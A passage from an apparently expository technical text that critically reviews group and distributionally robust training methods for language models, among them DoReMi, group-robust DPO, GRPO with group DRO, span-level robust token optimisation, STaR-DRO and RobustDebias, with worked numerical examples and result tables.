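The Pile experiment shows that the new mixture was better than the default one, which the Pile's makers had chosen by rules of thumb. It is weaker evidence for the worst-group objective, because another method might have found an equally good mixture. On GLaM, tuning on the tasks found one, although it used information that DoReMi does not need. The mixture also depends on the proxy model. A proxy with 1 billion parameters put most of the extra weight on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, instead of Common Crawl. Xie and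 colleagues take this as a sign that the problem may have several local solutions. Both solutions favour varied web text, so raising its share by hand might have produced part of the gain.

DoReMi is also a method for efficient training rather than for removing shortcuts, which may hold in every source.

### People who compare answers

In preference training, a group can be a set of people whose judgements the model learns from. The usual starting point is DPO. Its loss comes from the earlier formula for preference training, which gives the reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is therefore

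$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\tau h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with $\tau = 1/\beta$.

Like the loss of a reward model, the DPO loss is that of a classifier with two labels. Each answer contributes a single number to the loss, however many tokens it has, and each comparison counts once in its group's average. This restores much of the classification setting in which group DRO works well. But the answers come from a fixed dataset, so DPO still doesn't train the model on text it has just written.

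*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group objective to this loss. Because protecting the worst-off group can harm the average, the paper also gives a compromise between the two:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_{g} L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average DPO loss in group $g$, the weights $\mu_g$ add up to 1, and $\chi$ lies between 0 (the average only) and 1 (the worst group only).

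Suppose that raters choose between a brief and a detailed answer. In group A, which supplies 80% of the comparisons, 90% prefer the brief answer. In group B, 30% do. The model cannot tell who is asking, so it needs a single probability that the brief answer wins. If the $\mu_g$ are the groups' shares of the data, the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| χ | Probability that the brief answer wins | Loss, group A | Loss, group B |
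|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At $\chi = 1$ the model favours neither answer. Any $\chi$ above 0.58 gives the same result, because the two losses are already equal at 0.58.

However, equal losses are not quite fair to group A. Its raters agree with each other more, so a model trained only for them could reach a loss of 0.33, while the best possible loss for group B is 0.61. At $\chi = 1$, group A's loss is 0.37 above its minimum and group B's is only 0.08 above. Equalising these excess losses instead would give a probability of 0.62. Groups of people, like topics, differ in how hard they are to predict, so preference data need a baseline too.

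Grouping raters helps a developer balance different tastes. To make the model independent of answer length, the developer would instead need to group comparisons by whether the longer answer won. A bonus for length alone would lower the loss in one group and raise it in the other, so it would not help the worst-off group.

Distributionally robust DPO needs no groups. It minimises the loss under the worst distribution of comparisons $Q$ within some distance $\rho$ of the training data $\hat P$:

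$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, \hat P) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]$$

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists a version that uses either the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which limits how much $Q$ may reweight the existing comparisons, or the Wasserstein distance, which limits how far it may move them. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst distribution multiplies the weight of each comparison by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where the constant $\eta$ depends on $\rho$.

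This weighting can go wrong when raters make mistakes. With $\eta = 1$, a comparison gets nine times as much weight if the model gives its recorded outcome a probability of 0.1 as it would if the probability were 0.9. If the model is right and the rater chose the wrong answer, training concentrates on the error. JTT had the same problem with mislabelled images. Robust versions of DPO guard against different shifts, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) describes one of them, DrDPO, as a defence against noisy data.

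### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

GRPO can stand for group-robust preference optimisation, but it more often means group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method. From here on, GRPO has the second meaning. In this method, a "group" is a set of answers that the model has written to one prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the set's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the set's rewards. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, it scores about 1.73 and the others score about −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely.

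In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues add group DRO to GRPO. Their groups are levels of difficulty, which they measure during training. For each problem, they track how often the model finds at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and they sort the problems into bins by this rate. A problem changes bins as the model improves. They test two methods separately:

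- **Prompt-GDRO** keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and multiplies the scores of the answers by a weight that grows exponentially with this average.
- **Rollout-GDRO** leaves the weights alone but lets the model write more answers to some problems than to others, with an average of four per problem.

Rollout-GDRO allocates computation across bins of problems rather than optimising a worst-group objective in the usual sense. For a fixed total number of answers, training noise is smallest when the number of answers per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. If two equally large bins have variances of 1 and 9, generating two answers to each problem in the first bin and six in the second reduces the noise by a fifth compared with generating four answers to every problem.

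They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The absolute gains are 5 to 7 points, and the paper's headline figures of about 10% are relative improvements. Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results of every method in the comparison.

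The main results are also averages, so they are better evidence for faster learning than for more even performance across groups. The only worst-group result comes from a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

Prompt-GDRO may not give the most weight to the bins with the most errors. The scores of the answers to one problem always add up to zero, as in the example with four answers. By the paper's definition of the loss, easy and hard problems therefore both start each update with a loss of zero, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. Differences between bins come from that penalty and from changes during the update. This follows from the paper's formulas, but the researchers do not discuss it. If every answer to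 a problem is wrong, all the scores are zero, and no weight can make the problem useful for training. In classification, by contrast, an example that the model gets completely wrong has a large gradient.

Reinforcement learning reduces exposure bias because the model trains on its own answers. But a problem's difficulty level describes how well the model does on it, not why the model fails. If a shortcut gave correct answers to most training problems, those problems would count as easy.

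### Spans within an answer

Jin and colleagues apply robust weights to parts of an answer. Their method, distributionally robust token optimisation, cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens. It cuts at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, since these often begin a new reasoning step. A span's loss is the average of its tokens' reinforcement-learning losses.

One version of the method weights spans exponentially by their loss. The other replaces the average loss $\bar L$ with

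$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_L$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the losses across spans and $\rho$ sets the strength. For three spans with losses of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the value $\rho = 0.1$ from the experiments, this is equivalent to weights of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.46. The adjustment is mild compared with group DRO, which could put all the weight on the third span.

At the start of an update, the loss on a token is the negative of its advantage, which estimates how much better that token was than the model's usual choice. Giving more weight to high-loss spans therefore emphasises those that turned out worse than expected, so the model learns somewhat more from failures than from successes.

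Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples. Their main baseline is reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which gives rewards to individual tokens but has no robust weights. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | RTO | Standard-deviation version | Exponential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Same, with a request for reasoning | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
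| Same, in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

Each result comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gain on competition mathematics amounts to 22 problems out of 500. The gain was largest on ordinary school arithmetic, the test closest to the training data, and much smaller on the Spanish translation. One would not expect this pattern if the method mainly protected against distribution shifts. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on the same arithmetic dataset, RTO scored 80.2% and the robust versions scored 79.8% and 80.1%.

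Dividing answers into spans seems to help in some cases. Treating each answer as one span lowered the standard-deviation version's score on competition mathematics from 22.4% to 18.6%, but hardly changed the exponential version's score. In programming, the standard-deviation version raised accuracy on one benchmark from 60.6% to 69.0%, but plain supervised fine-tuning reached 69.4%, so the gain mostly reflects a weak baseline.

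No one labels the spans or checks what they have in common. Like CVaR DRO, the method raises the weight of whatever currently has a high loss, so it could counteract a shortcut only if the shortcut's failures were among the highest-loss spans.

### Categories in structured outputs

Groups are easier to define when the output has a fixed structure. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models to annotate messages between patients and healthcare providers. For each sentence, the model writes one or more annotations, each with one of nine codes for the kind of communication, one of 38 sub-codes, and the words that support the choice. The codes serve as groups and are uneven in size, with 930 annotations for giving information and only 26 for asking about a patient's social circumstances.

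Their method changes group DRO in three main ways. It smooths each group's loss over time, so that one unusual batch has little effect. It allows the adversarial weight $q_g$ of an easy group to be exactly zero. And it converts these weights into multipliers that never fall below 1:

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{Gq_g - 1}{G-1}\right]_+^{\gamma}$$

$G$ is the number of groups, $U$ is the largest possible multiplier, $\gamma$ shapes the curve, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. With nine groups, $U = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, a group with an adversarial weight of 0.3 gets a multiplier of 3.8, while one with 0.1 keeps a multiplier of 1. The training loss divides by the sum of the multipliers, so the easy groups still lose some relative influence.

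A multiplier can apply to the tokens of one annotation instead of the whole output, since a cue may affect only a few tokens in a long answer. This works because the format shows which tokens belong to which code, but ordinary prose has no such markers.

Fodeh and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and standard group DRO on four Llama models. These are the F1 scores for the codes:

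| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse. STaR-DRO raised code scores by 1.1 to 2.2 points in three of the four models and barely changed the smallest model's score, although Fodeh and colleagues write that code scores rose at all four sizes. It raised sub-code scores in every model, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

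The results also support the earlier point that a lower next-token loss does not always mean better output. In the 3-billion-parameter model, group DRO lowered the average loss over the nine groups from 0.328 to 0.301, but the F1 score for codes fell by 2.1 points. Fodeh and colleagues measure evenness mainly by the loss in each group because, they argue, it is the most direct measure of what training changes. But a clinic would care more about how often the model finds the rare codes.

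Stronger regularisation helped, as it did for image classifiers. With ten times as much weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the loss fell in all nine groups, and the highest group loss dropped from about 0.34 to 0.29.

### Demographic groups and stereotypes

Of these studies, *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) measures an unwanted feature most directly. It fine-tunes BERT and three similar models to predict masked words, so it does not cover text generators. The training sentences mention people of different genders, races and religions. The method, RobustDebias, uses a small additional network to group the sentences by the model's internal representations, with extra weight on rarer demographic categories. It then trains on the largest losses within these groups.

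The main test offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical way to complete a sentence. A score of 50% means that the model favours each equally often:

| Model | ERM | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.9 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |

RobustDebias came closest to 50% with all four models, without making them worse at preferring meaningful completions to meaningless ones. Closeness to 50% tests for independence from stereotypes, not only for equal losses.

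The reason for the improvement is less clear. The groups separate sentences about gender from sentences about religion, and a stereotype can hold throughout either group. Focusing on the largest losses may push the model away from confident guesses about the masked person, much as equal losses for "he" and "she" did in the earlier example about doctors. If so, selecting difficult sentences matters more than dividing them into demographic groups.

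The comparison with group DRO is also doubtful. The formula that Gandhi and colleagues print for it weights each group by its share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average loss. If the experiments used that formula, the first two columns of the table show the same method, and the 6.5-point gap between them for RoBERTa is due to chance. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per method, so differences of a few points between the other methods may also be due to chance.
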